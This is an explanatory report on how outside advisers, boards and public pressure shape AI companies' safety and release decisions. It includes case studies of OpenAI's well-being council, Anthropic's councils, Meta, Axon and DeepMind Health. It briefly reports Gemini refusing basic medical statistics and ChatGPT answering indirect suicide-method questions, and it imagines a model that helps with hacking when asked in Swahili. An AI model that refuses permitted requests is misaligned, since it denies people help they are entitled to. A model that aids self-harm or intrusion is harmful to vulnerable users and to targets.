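# Stakeholder Input into AI Developers' Safety Research and Release Decisions

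## What counts as stakeholder input, and how much power can it carry?

Stakeholder input into AI development is the advice, testing, criticism and pressure through which people outside a company's management try to influence what it builds and releases. The developers are chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, which train large general-purpose AI models. A model that can answer medical questions may also be able to help someone break into a hospital's computers, so developers test for dangerous abilities and mostly decide for themselves what to do about the results. Outsiders' power ranges from being invited to comment to choosing a company's directors.

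A release decision determines whether a company makes a model available, to whom, and with which safeguards. It has a date, and anyone who objects can ask for a later one. A decision about safety research determines which problems the company pays people to study, and how many people and how much computing power it assigns to them. Companies usually make these decisions over months, through budgets, hiring plans and reassignments, so outsiders have no obvious moment to object.

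Stakeholders can have power over a release without having any over research. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) assesses influence separately for each area of decision. In its illustration, a company could give the public a modest role in releasing models and a much stronger one in writing the rules its models follow.

### Stakeholders and channels

A stakeholder is anyone with an interest in a developer's decisions, including users, staff, investors, governments and people who never use the product. An affected community is a group of people who bear the consequences of an AI system, whether or not they use it. If a welfare office buys software that ranks applications, the caseworker uses the software, but the ranking affects the applicant. *RelAItionship Building* (2025), a review of research that involves people in AI design, found that more papers involved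 the users of an AI system's decisions (24) than involved the people subject to them (14). *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) argues that information and consent are not enough unless people also have some agency, whether they are closest to a system or further from it.

Outsiders reach a developer through five channels:

- An advisory council is a group of outsiders whom the company chooses to give advice that it need not follow.
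- A seat on a board or trust brings the outsider into the company's own government, where directors vote on its business and trustees may elect directors.
- In an outside evaluation, independent specialists test a model and report on what it can do and how well its safeguards hold.
- A public input exercise is a structured survey, vote or deliberation in which members of the public say how a model should behave.
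- Outside pressure needs no invitation, and includes lawsuits, press campaigns, open letters and complaints to regulators.

### A scale of decision rights

A decision right is a recognised power over a decision. Ordered roughly from weakest to strongest, decision rights are the rights to be informed, to be consulted, to publish, to delay, to veto, to appoint those who decide, and to decide.

Where publishing belongs on this scale is debatable. In *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance*, the political scientist Fung (2006) distinguished five degrees of authority. From lowest to highest, they are benefit to the participants alone, influence through public opinion, formal advice to officials, joint government with officials, and direct authority. This order puts public opinion below advice, but his example of influence through public opinion is the commission on the attacks of 11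 September 2001. Congress created it to make recommendations, yet he argued that it owed its influence mainly to public interest in its report. For AI companies, there is a good case for ranking publication above private advice. A company can ignore private advice without anyone noticing, whereas customers, journalists and regulators can act on a published finding.

The right to appoint is also an awkward fit, because it is power over who decides, rather than over a particular decision. Trustees who elect directors cannot stop a release, though they may be able to replace the directors who allowed it. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, elect a majority of the company's directors.

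| Channel | Right it usually carries | What the company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory council | To be consulted | Choice of members, of questions and of response |
| Seat on a board | A share in deciding; on some committees, to delay | Executives' control over much of what directors see |
| Seat on a trust | To appoint the deciders | Each particular decision |
| Outside evaluation | To be informed; to publish, where the contract allows | Access to the model, and sometimes a say over the text |
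| Public input exercise | To be consulted | The question, the timing and the use of the answers |
| Outside pressure | No right inside the company, though a court or regulator may impose a delay or a ban | The whole decision, until a court or regulator acts |

A contract or charter can give a channel for stakeholder input more or less power. For instance, a company could promise in advance to adopt the result of a public vote, and the voters would then make the decision.

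Who starts the process matters as well. Ovadya and colleagues built a six-level scale of how much power a company, or any other single authority, transfers to a democratic process. At level 0 the authority decides alone. At level 1 it chooses when to ask for input and on what question, and interprets the answer as it likes. At level 2 the process produces a finished decision, which takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed beforehand. Level 3 removes the veto. At level 4 a set condition, such as the planned deployment of a new model, automatically triggers a binding process, and at level 5 the participants also control when and how such processes run. Ovadya and colleagues put Meta's Oversight Board, a body of outsiders that reviews the company's content moderation, at level 4 for its rulings on individual posts, which bind the company, and at level 1 for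 its opinions on policy, which are only advisory.

### Arnstein's ladder

The best-known ranking of participation by power comes from American city planning. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation in Model Cities, a federal programme for run-down neighbourhoods. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) defines participation as a redistribution of power to people excluded from political and economic life, and ranks the kinds of participation she had seen in federal programmes on eight rungs.

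She called the two lowest, manipulation and therapy, nonparticipation. In manipulation, officials try to win people's support by appointing them to rubber-stamp committees. In therapy, officials treat the participants as the problem. Her example is a father in Pennsylvania whose baby died after a hospital doctor sent it home. He complained to the board of a local anti-poverty agency, which invited him to its child-care sessions for parents instead of investigating the hospital.

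The middle group, tokenism, consists of informing, consultation and placation. Informing is one-way communication from officials to residents. Consultation adds surveys and hearings, but with no assurance that residents' answers will be taken into account. In placation, a few hand-picked people sit on a board or committee and can advise or plan indefinitely, but the powerholders keep the right to judge their advice. A corporate advisory council closely fits the description of placation.

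The top group, citizen power, begins with partnership, in which the two sides negotiate a division of power that neither can change alone. Under delegated power, citizens hold most of the seats or a veto, and under citizen control, they run the programme.

In Philadelphia, residents won a partnership with the city after their leaders threatened a protest. City officials had called a hasty meeting to get the leaders to endorse an application of more than 400 pages that they had not helped to write. The threat won the leaders two weeks to study the text, and they replaced the weak advisory role it gave residents with shared power. Their organisation got five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month, part of which paid for its own planners and organisers. The city agency could not send a plan to the city council until the residents had reviewed it and the two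 sides had settled their differences, though federal law still gave the council the final veto. Of the first 75 Model Cities, Arnstein counted about fifteen that had shared power to a significant degree. All but one of those had done so because of residents' anger, not on the city's initiative.

Money for independent experts matters because a right to participate is of little use to people who cannot judge the proposals. An official 1968 study, summarised by Arnstein, found that residents in most of the programmes did not get enough information to review the agencies' plans. Commercial secrecy can leave outsiders at an AI company similarly uninformed.

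Arnstein's ladder needs adjustment before it can be applied to AI companies. She wrote about poor residents facing city hall, whereas the outsiders who advise AI developers are often professors and former officials. A council of such people could climb from placation to a veto while affected communities gained nothing. Fung's scheme addresses this by separating who takes part, how they discuss and decide, and how much authority they have. Arnstein acknowledged that neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc, and that a real ladder of participation might have 150 rungs without sharp divisions between them.

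### Work, consultation and justice

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, sorted participation by the relationship between developers and everyone else. Participation as work is the labour that people contribute to AI systems, often unknowingly or without pay. Photographers supplied the pictures in ImageNet, a collection that developers used to build many image-recognition systems, and low-paid online workers labelled them. Web users also label pictures when they prove to a website that they are human. Participation as consultation consists of short projects, such as a workshop, in which designers ask people for their views and then continue without them. The paper gives concern for intellectual property as one reason for the lack of longer partnerships.

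Participation as justice means a lasting partnership that benefits both sides. According to *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024), this would include communities helping to decide whether a model should be built at all, as well as how. Sloane and colleagues doubted that a company selling products at scale could maintain such partnerships, because they need continual upkeep in each new place and proprietary work limits what the partners may know.

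They also warned of "participation-washing", which in its plainest form means presenting consultation as shared power when the participants could not have changed the decision. Detecting it requires finding out which options were open to them. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) did this for 80 research papers that reported using participatory methods. All 80 projects let participants shape the user interface. Eight let them influence the system's scope and purpose, and eight let them influence the design of the underlying model. None let them reject AI as the solution, partly because the sample consisted of AI projects. These were research projects, not product launches, but participants seem to have no more power in commercial practice. *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) concluded from interviews that participation in company labs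 gave participants no decision-making power.

### What the ladder leaves out

Arnstein's ladder ranks participation by how much power participants have, not by whether they were right or their advice improved the decision. Fung objected that Arnstein combined a description of influence with approval of it, and that in some settings consultation suits the public better than full control. *User involvement in regulation*, a study of how patients and other service users contribute to inspections of health and social care in England, reports a similar criticism and says it is useful to examine what involvement achieves at each level. A company that binds itself to a badly informed vote gives away power and may make its model less safe. For that reason, Ovadya and colleagues assess the quality of a process separately from its level, asking among other things whether participants had the critical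 information and represented the population concerned.

The larger bodies of evidence come from environmental policy. *The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions* (Beierle, 2000) used 239 published case studies to examine the worry that bargaining among interest groups would crowd out good science. In most of them, it found evidence that stakeholders had improved on the status quo and added information or analysis. *Does stakeholder participation improve environmental governance?* (Newig, Jager and colleagues, 2023) compared the strength of the environmental protections produced by 305 public decisions in 22 Western democracies. The participants' power to shape the decision was the most stable predictor of strong protections.

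That is some support for giving outsiders a say in decisions and not just a hearing, but it is weaker than it looks. A strict plan is not necessarily a sound one, and Newig and colleagues also found that the participants' own attitude to the environment strongly predicted the result. People given power presumably use it to get what they want, so investors impatient for revenue might use a larger say over releases to get weaker safeguards.

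### One objection from three positions

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in three weeks. The model refuses to help users break into computer networks when they ask in English but helps when they ask in Swahili. Three people discover the fault independently, and each wants the developer to delay the release until it fixes the problem.

Suppose a member of a developer's advisory council raises a fault in an unreleased model at a meeting. The executives may repair the fault, release the model on time with a warning, or do nothing. If she has signed a confidentiality agreement, she cannot tell anyone else. She can resign, but people outside the company may never learn why. Her influence depends on whether she convinces someone with authority.

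If an evaluator's contract lets him publish his findings, he can report the fault to the company privately and say that he will publish on release day. He cannot change the release date, but the company has a reason to act before then because its customers and regulators will read about the fault. He has to leave out the exact prompts, which would show attackers how to trigger the fault, and the company may press him to leave out more. It may also refuse him access to its next model.

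Some board committees, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, can delay releases. A director on such a committee can get a release postponed without the chief executive's agreement if she persuades enough of her colleagues on the committee. But she must first learn of a fault, and in most companies that depends on the staff whose work she is checking. Whoever appoints the directors may later replace her.

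If all three were wrong, and the alarming answers contained nothing an attacker could use, the council member has taken up an hour of the company's time, the evaluator has to publish a correction, and the director has delayed a harmless product for several weeks. The director has the most power whether she is right or wrong, so the company has the most reason to make sure she gets good evidence.

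If the fault was real, it may have arisen because nobody at the company was working on safeguards in less widely used languages. The council member can recommend creating a team for this work, and the evaluator can say publicly that the company has none. If the director's committee has authority only over releases, it cannot create the team either, but it could refuse to lift the delay until the company had hired one.

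## How are external advisory boards set up, and who chooses the members?

*How to design an AI ethics board*, published by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier in April 2023, groups the options for setting up a board under five headings: responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. It defines an ethics board as any group intended to promote ethical behaviour in an organisation, so its examples include committees of employees as well as councils of outsiders. The paper examines which options would best help a board reduce risks, especially threats to large numbers of lives. Most of these options also determine how much power the company keeps.

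### Design choices that keep power with the company

A board's responsibilities can range from advising the directors to overseeing each model release. Schuett and colleagues also considered boards that help to assess risks, review how the company manages risk, interpret its published principles, or receive reports from whistleblowers. An advisory board can have a very broad role. It might argue for more safety research or warn against an investor who cares mainly about profit, but it usually cannot force the directors to act. Overseeing releases is a narrower role but more useful for stopping a dangerous product, particularly if the board can delay or veto a release. A company therefore keeps the most power when it asks a board for advice on its general approach and gives it no role in individual releases.

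Giving an advisory board more duties can backfire, because the company's own teams may look less carefully for dangers if they expect the board to catch them. A board that meets only occasionally may just have time for a quick check of the teams' reasoning.

An internal board, whose members are employees, is the legal structure that a company can control most easily. Senior managers can disband it, and its members may damage their careers by arguing against a profitable product, but they know whom to ask for information. The Institutional Review Committee at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, seems to have been an internal board, and Schuett and colleagues credited it with a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Microsoft's AETHER committee, which had 20 members and advised the company's leadership, regularly invited engineers to its working groups.

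An external board can be a separate organisation with a contract that requires the company to follow its decisions. Or the company can sign a contract with each adviser, without the advisers forming a separate organisation. Schuett and colleagues expected few companies to accept a strong external board, because it would limit the companies' independence.

The first members are especially important, since a bad choice can end a board before it begins work. The company's directors can appoint them or set up a formation committee to search for candidates. If the members then choose their own successors, the company cannot gradually fill the board with people it finds agreeable. Schuett and colleagues also propose protecting members from removal over the substance of their decisions. A company that appoints everyone for short terms keeps more control, because it can decline to renew a critic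 instead of dismissing one. It can also ask for so little of the members' time that they cannot study anything closely. Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment, held two official meetings a year with its ethics board and contacted the members occasionally in between.

Voting and meeting rules can favour the company. Suppose a board of ten needs a simple majority to recommend against a release, and three members miss the meeting. The objectors need four of the remaining seven votes if the rules count only the members present, but six if they count the whole board. If only the company can call a meeting, it may announce a release between two scheduled meetings and leave the board to discuss it afterwards.

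An external board can enforce a binding decision only through its contract with the company, so the worst legal consequence of disobeying is liability for breach of contract. A company that expects large revenues from a model might accept that liability. The contract may also let the company's directors override the external board. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of only one board that could bind its company, Meta's Oversight Board. Advisers without a binding vote can still publish their views or resign publicly, if their agreements with the company allow it.

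A company that pays a board directly can also weaken it by using the money as leverage, so Schuett and colleagues preferred to route funds through an intermediary such as a trust.

For information that isn't public, an external board depends largely on what the company decides to share. The company could withhold an unflattering test result, send it late or bury it in a long document. Members can check what they are told by talking to employees they trust or by hiring an auditor, but both take time, and an auditor also costs money.

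### Google's council of 2019

Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council lasted about a week. Google appointed eight members, planned four meetings a year and promised to publish a report summarising the discussions. Two of the appointments angered employees, who circulated petitions to remove those members, and a group calling itself Googlers Against Transphobia published a statement. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned on Twitter in protest at how Google had set up the council, and Google then closed it.

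Google had already announced the names when employees objected, so it could only defend the two appointees, drop them or abandon the council, and any of these would have embarrassed it. Schuett and colleagues concluded from cases like this that a formation committee, with enough time and expertise to vet people, will often be the better method. Such a committee could have asked employees about candidates before any names became public.

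A selection committee would not have settled who was entitled to choose the members of Google's council. Google would presumably have appointed the committee, and some employees might have rejected any list that included the two advisers the petitioners opposed. A council made up only of members acceptable to Google's staff would have had a different weakness, because the staff do not represent the public either. The petitioners got rid of the two advisers, along with the rest of the council, but gained no say over Google's decisions about AI.

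### OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI

OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025, after two months of pressure over how its chatbot, ChatGPT, treated vulnerable users. In August, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had killed himself, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for wrongful death (Fortune, 2025). In September, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer-protection law, opened an inquiry (Ammon News, *OpenAI forms expert council to bolster safety measures after FTC inquiry*). On 30 September, US Senator Cassidy (2025) wrote to Altman that teenagers had taken their own lives after AI platforms influenced them. The timing suggests that the pressure hastened the council's creation, although OpenAI said it had begun informally consulting many of the experts earlier in the year.

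The company chose eight people. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* described their fields as psychology, psychiatry, human-computer interaction, child development and clinical practice:

- David Bickham studies how social media affects young people's mental health.
- Mathilde Cerioli works on AI and children's cognitive and emotional development.
- Munmun De Choudhury uses computing to study how online technology affects mental health.
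- Tracy Dennis-Tiwary is a psychologist who creates digital games for mental health.
- Sara Johansen is a psychiatrist.
- David Mohr studies how technology can help to prevent and treat depression and anxiety.
- Andrew Przybylski is a psychologist who researches video games and social media.
- Robert Ross is a former paediatrician who ran a large health foundation in California.

By June 2026 OpenAI's page about the council listed only six of the original eight members, omitting Johansen and Przybylski without explanation. The two may have resigned, finished a fixed term or left for reasons unconnected with OpenAI. The page kept its original date and described the remaining six as the "initial group", so a new reader could not tell from it that anyone had left.

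OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) gives the council's members the role of advising the company, posing questions and helping to define healthy interactions with AI for people of all ages. OpenAI promised regular check-ins and recurring meetings on subjects such as how a chatbot should behave in sensitive situations. It also wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make", which makes the company answerable for a bad decision and means that the council cannot make or block decisions.

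OpenAI appears to have kept control on each of the five design choices. It gave the council a general advisory role with no stated part in releases, and did not describe a separate legal body. It chose the members, including people who had already advised it and whose advice it presumably liked. It did not announce a voting procedure or any right for members to see documents or hire their own experts.

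OpenAI's example of the experts' influence predates the council's formal creation. While developing parental controls for ChatGPT, OpenAI asked individual experts which controls to build first and how to notify parents when a teenager seemed to be in distress. OpenAI said their feedback shaped the tone of those messages, which was useful because a badly worded alert could frighten a parent or humiliate a child.

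However, advisers who answer separately never form a common position. If five of eight had each told OpenAI the controls were too weak, each might have assumed the others were satisfied. The questions OpenAI described were also about priorities and wording. OpenAI does not mention asking whether teenagers should have had access to ChatGPT before the controls were ready.

Critics also objected that the council had no specialist in suicide prevention, although more than forty experts had called for that expertise, according to ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT*. Deciding how a chatbot should discuss suicide is difficult because it can refuse too little or too much. Fortune described a study in which ChatGPT consistently answered some indirect questions about suicide methods that McBain, one of the researchers, considered red flags. Google's Gemini refused even requests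 for basic medical statistics, and McBain thought Google might have gone too far. A specialist in suicide prevention could help a company avoid both mistakes.

OpenAI did have other clinicians to ask. Mohr's work on depression is closely related to suicide prevention, and the company also consulted a separate group, its Global Physician Network, which included psychiatrists and people trained in crisis intervention. But OpenAI decides which group to consult on each question. If it asks the physicians about suicide prevention, the council may never discuss the issue over which the company was taken to court.

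In February 2026, OpenAI said in *An update on our mental health-related work* that it was working with the council and the physicians on a ChatGPT feature called Trusted Contact, which it began to introduce in May. An adult user can nominate a friend or relative for OpenAI to alert if the user seems to be at serious risk of self-harm. Software flags the conversation and tells the user that OpenAI may alert the contact. Trained staff then review the case, and if they share the concern, OpenAI sends the contact a brief notice that contains none of the chat.

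OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) credits the council, more than 260 physicians, and outside organisations including the American Psychological Association, and quotes De Choudhury, who welcomed the feature. An outsider cannot tell which parts of the feature came from the council, or whether members asked for something that OpenAI turned down. Companies rarely include criticism when they announce a product, and this announcement does not mention that the council had objected to erotic chats in ChatGPT.

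### Anthropic's two councils

Anthropic created two advisory councils in 2025 and gave neither a stated role in releasing models. Anthropic (2025) announced the Economic Advisory Council in April with eight members and added two in May. All ten were academics. They advise the company on how AI affects jobs, economic growth and society, and their advice informs the research agenda of the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks those effects. In *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI’s Economic Impact on New Council* (Hendrick, 2025), council member Anton Korinek described his role as offering research guidance and feedback on the company's assessments of economic impact.

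The economists can therefore influence what Anthropic studies, which is unusual for outside advisers, but only within a single project. Anthropic did not say that they had any control over the project's budget. They can recommend a survey of people who have lost jobs to AI, for example, but they cannot make the company pay for it.

The members also do not represent the people whose jobs are at risk, although some have worked on their behalf. According to *Ioana Marinescu*, the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's profile of another member, she helped bring labour market analysis into the US government's 2023 merger guidelines, the first version to address effects on workers explicitly. She may well understand the threat to call-centre staff better than most of them do, but they did not choose her and cannot replace her if she neglects them.

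The National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council has a more commercial purpose, which is mainly to help Anthropic find national-security uses for its AI and deepen its partnerships with government. When Anthropic (2025) announced the council in August, it also mentioned a $200 million agreement with the Department of Defense. The eleven members at the time included two former senators, a former acting secretary of defense, a former deputy director of the CIA and two former heads of the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons.

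Schuett and colleagues described an ethics board that might caution a company about military partnerships, because some of them could increase risk. Anthropic's council has nearly the opposite job, which is to help the company work with the military. Its members might still improve safety. The former nuclear officials know which information would help someone build a weapon, and Anthropic also asked the council to support standards for responsible use. But advisers with that job are in an awkward position to argue that the company should turn down a military contract.

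One member, Richard Fontaine, was also a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust when Anthropic announced the council. As a trustee he helps choose the directors who supervise management, while the council helps management expand its government work. Anthropic did not say whether it pays council members. Pay would matter more in Fontaine's case than in the others', because the trust's independence depends on its trustees having no financial stake in the company.

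### An adviser appointed through a lawsuit

Meta made Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, an adviser in August 2025 as part of a lawsuit settlement. He had sued the company for defamation, alleging that its chatbot falsely said he took part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, as Fortune (2025) reported in April. He sought more than $5 million. He became a consultant to Meta's Product Policy team, according to Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim*. His task is to help Meta reduce political bias in its models and make the chatbot less likely to invent facts.

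Starbuck had direct experience of one of those problems. If the chatbot did accuse him of joining a riot, he knew how such an error can damage a person's reputation and had more reason than most professors to insist that Meta correct it. That experience is less relevant to political bias. Gülen (2025), in *Meta partners with conservative figure on AI bias issues*, pointed out that he was not an expert in developing or training AI. PinkNews' *Meta appoints notorious anti-LGBTQ+ conspiracy theorist Robby Starbuck as AI bias advisor* (2025) objected to his politics and described his pressure campaigns against companies including Walmart and Ford, which had cut back their diversity programmes.

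A model that one activist considers neutral may seem biased to the people he campaigns against. Meta could have addressed this by appointing several advisers who disagreed with one another and asking them all to judge the same chatbot answers. Its settlement with one man was not designed to do that, and it did not include other people about whom the chatbot had made false claims.

Starbuck does seem to have reached people who build the models. Eulerpool's *Meta agrees with Robby Starbuck on collaboration for politically neutral AI* (2025) reported that he had discussed model training with Meta's managers and engineers. He avoided an interviewer's question about whether Meta had paid him. His lawsuit gave him the leverage to win a position for himself. Arnstein's Philadelphia residents got similar leverage by threatening a protest, but they won seats for an organisation.

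### What the companies disclosed

The table shows what the companies disclosed about each arrangement when they announced it. For OpenAI, it also includes information from the company's later posts about the council.

| Adviser or council | Who appoints | Term | Pay | Published charter | Published advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Expert Council | OpenAI | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | OpenAI's own summaries |
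| Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council | Anthropic | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic's National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council | Anthropic | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Robby Starbuck at Meta | Meta and Starbuck, by settlement | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since advisers may speak more frankly in private and a former intelligence official cannot discuss every threat in public. These reasons do not explain why a company would withhold the length of an adviser's term or the size of the fee, which outsiders need to know to judge the adviser's independence. An adviser who earns a large fee and needs the company to renew the appointment each year has more to lose by objecting than an unpaid adviser with a fixed three-year term.

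Axon's ethics board was more open about its pay and advice. Members received $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each board meeting they attended, so a member who attended both official meetings in a year received $15,000 plus travel expenses. The board also published two annual reports, so readers could compare its advice with what Axon later did.

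## What happens when advisers disagree with the company?

Outsiders can learn more about advisers' influence from disagreements than from agreement, because a company that agrees with its advisers might have done the same thing without them. Three disagreements became public in some detail: OpenAI's Expert Council opposed erotic chats in ChatGPT, Axon's ethics board opposed a drone armed with a Taser, and the reviewers of DeepMind Health wanted that unit to stay separate from Google. None of these groups could block a decision, but they had different opportunities to make their objections public.

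### OpenAI's "adult mode"

In October 2025, Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults who had verified their age. He had not warned his staff, and OpenAI had introduced the Expert Council only hours earlier, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. OpenAI planned to launch the feature, which became known as adult mode, in the first quarter of 2026.

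OpenAI briefed the council on its plan for adult mode in January. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that the members had unanimously objected, and that OpenAI had told them it would go ahead anyway. The company seems to have informed the council about the plan without asking whether to build adult mode.

The members mainly worried that erotic chats could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that children would get around the age checks. One member pointed to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, and warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder's summary mentions a unanimous vote, but its fuller account and Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* describe only unanimous objections, so the council may never have voted formally.

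OpenAI uses software to predict which users are under 18. At one point, it mistook about 12 per cent of minors for adults. Around 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week, so at that error rate about 12 million would have had access to erotic chats. OpenAI told the Journal that its software performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be completely foolproof.

That is a weak reply to the council. An error rate that is normal for the industry exposes far more children when a product is as popular as ChatGPT. Even a perfect age check would have done nothing about emotional dependence, which can affect adults too.

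The council could only advise. OpenAI kept working on a text-only version and pushed back the launch several times. In early March it postponed adult mode again, saying it wanted to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users". On 26 March, Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported, citing the Financial Times, that OpenAI had put the feature on hold indefinitely. There was still no launch date in September, when Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content.

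The council has therefore got what it wanted so far, but its advice is only one possible reason for the delay. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT 'Adult Mode' Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues* attributed the delay to "significant internal pushback from safety advisers". The advice can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI heard it in January and continued with its plans.

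Technical problems might have delayed the launch even if every adviser had approved. OpenAI's age prediction made errors, and the company was struggling to allow erotica while reliably blocking scenes of child abuse or non-consensual sex. It had also trained its earlier models to avoid sexual conversations, which made it harder to train them on sexual content.

Employees also objected, and some warned of compulsive use, increasingly extreme content and damage to users' real relationships. Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president of product policy, spoke out against adult mode, and OpenAI later fired her. Thubron reports in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* that the company said it dismissed her over a sex discrimination case, not her opposition to the feature. She denies the discrimination allegation.

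Investors thought adult mode offered little profit for the risk. They had recently seen xAI face bans in some regions after people used its chatbot, Grok, to create images undressing people, including minors. OpenAI was also concentrating on products for businesses, and it closed its video app, Sora, within days of shelving adult mode.

Publicity about the council can't have caused the delay in early March, because the Journal published its report afterwards. The publicity may have contributed to the indefinite hold later that month, since investors and customers could by then read what OpenAI's advisers thought.

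OpenAI's explanation for the hold is the best sign that the council had some influence. The company said it wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding what to do, which closely matches the council's concern about dependence. However, OpenAI's staff also worried about unhealthy attachment, so the company may have been responding to them. The council's advice did not stop the project in January, and outsiders can't tell whether it was the deciding factor in March.

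### Axon's ethics board

Axon created its AI ethics board in 2018 to advise it on police technology. The board had a dozen members, including academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). Axon did not have to follow the board's advice and sometimes rejected it.

On other occasions, Axon followed the board's advice. The board advised against facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon did not put the technology in any of its products. Members also believed they had influenced Axon's decision to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media. They insisted that Axon treat the community, rather than the police, as its ultimate customer, and in response the company set up a coalition of community leaders to comment on its products. These claims come from the Policing Project's *Statement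 of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). People tend to overestimate their own influence, but the members were criticizing Axon in that statement and had little reason to flatter it.

Axon first told the board about an armed drone more than a year before the resignations. Police would use it to disarm someone from a distance when an officer might otherwise have fired a gun. According to the Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones*, the board worried that police would misuse the drone, that having it would lead them to use more force, and that communities of colour would suffer most. In spring 2022, the board voted 8–4 to recommend against even a limited pilot. The members knew that Axon might proceed anyway, so they also told the company which controls a responsible pilot would need. They were starting to write a public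 report on the proposal.

On 2 June 2022, soon after mass shootings in Buffalo and at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a far larger plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places, surrounded by cameras that streamed live video. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, argued that the drones could do for shootings what sprinklers do for fires. He had promoted drones in schools since at least 2019, according to Fortune (2022), but the advisory board had never considered their use in mass shootings. Before the announcement, members pleaded with the company to hold back. They later accused it of breaking its commitment to consult them.

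Nine members resigned on 6 June. Only eight had voted against the pilot, so at least one of the nine was presumably willing to test a drone under narrow conditions but could not accept the plan for schools.

Axon said the same day that it was pausing the project, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). Smith said he had intended the announcement to "initiate a conversation", and that the discussion since had given the company a deeper appreciation of the issues. He promised to consult further.

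Of the three cases, Axon's is the clearest evidence that resigning can work. Many of the board members who resigned had already objected to an armed drone in a private vote, but Axon went ahead with an even bigger plan. It halted that plan within hours of their public resignation. The comparison isn't perfect, because putting armed drones in schools was much more provocative than a small police trial and would have drawn criticism without the board. But losing most of its ethics board in one day very likely made some difference to Axon.

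Smith had announced only a pause, which left Axon free to build the drone later. By September 2023, Axon had bought a company that made military drones. The purchase doesn't show that Axon had revived its plan for schools, since drones have many other uses. But the nine members who had resigned were no longer on the board to ask about Axon's plans for the new business.

### DeepMind Health's Independent Reviewers

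DeepMind developed Streams, an app that alerts doctors and nurses when a patient's test results suggest acute kidney injury. In late 2015, the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, gave DeepMind identifiable records of 1.6 million patients to test the app. DeepMind launched its health unit, DeepMind Health, in February 2016. It also created a panel of nine Independent Reviewers to scrutinise the unit's work and let them decide what to examine.

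DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman chose all nine members of the company's health review panel and wrote that the company needed people "to yell at us". The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) described unusually broad freedoms. Its members had signed no confidentiality agreement and could speak to the press whenever they liked. They elected their own chair and could spend their £50,000 budget on experts without DeepMind's approval. When they overspent by about £9,000, DeepMind covered the difference. Hetan Shah, the director of the Royal Statistical Society, told the Science Media Centre that other companies working with sensitive data should follow DeepMind's example. Still, the panel could not stop or delay a product, and its only obligation was to publish an annual report.

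For its first report, published in July 2017, the panel hired a lawyer to examine the transfer of patient records. He found no evidence that DeepMind had broken its contract or breached confidence, and concluded that the Royal Free was legally responsible for the data. A day before the report came out, the Information Commissioner, who enforces British data protection law, ruled that the Royal Free had broken that law. The panel had no role in reviewing the hospital that the regulator held responsible.

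The panel also hired security specialists, who found eleven weaknesses in DeepMind's systems, none of them severe. It criticised the original agreement with the Royal Free as unclear and said DeepMind had done too little to engage the public on its links with Google. It recommended that DeepMind publish all future contracts with the public sector, with as few redactions as possible.

DeepMind mostly accepted this criticism. After the Commissioner's ruling, it admitted that it had concentrated on tools for clinicians and neglected its accountability to patients and the public. It published contracts with two more hospital trusts, appointed a new head of information governance and held interviews and workshops with patients and the public. However, DeepMind and the Royal Free made one of the most important changes before the panel had published anything. They replaced their original agreement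 in November 2016, after *New Scientist* had criticised it that April.

In its second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) asked what would happen if Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, told the health unit to do something it had promised not to do, or if a new chief executive abandoned the promises. The panel urged DeepMind Health to strengthen its separation from Alphabet and find ways to ensure its public commitments would survive a change of leadership or a decision by its owners. In *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, King (2018) replied for the company that the reviewers' "robust challenges make us better".

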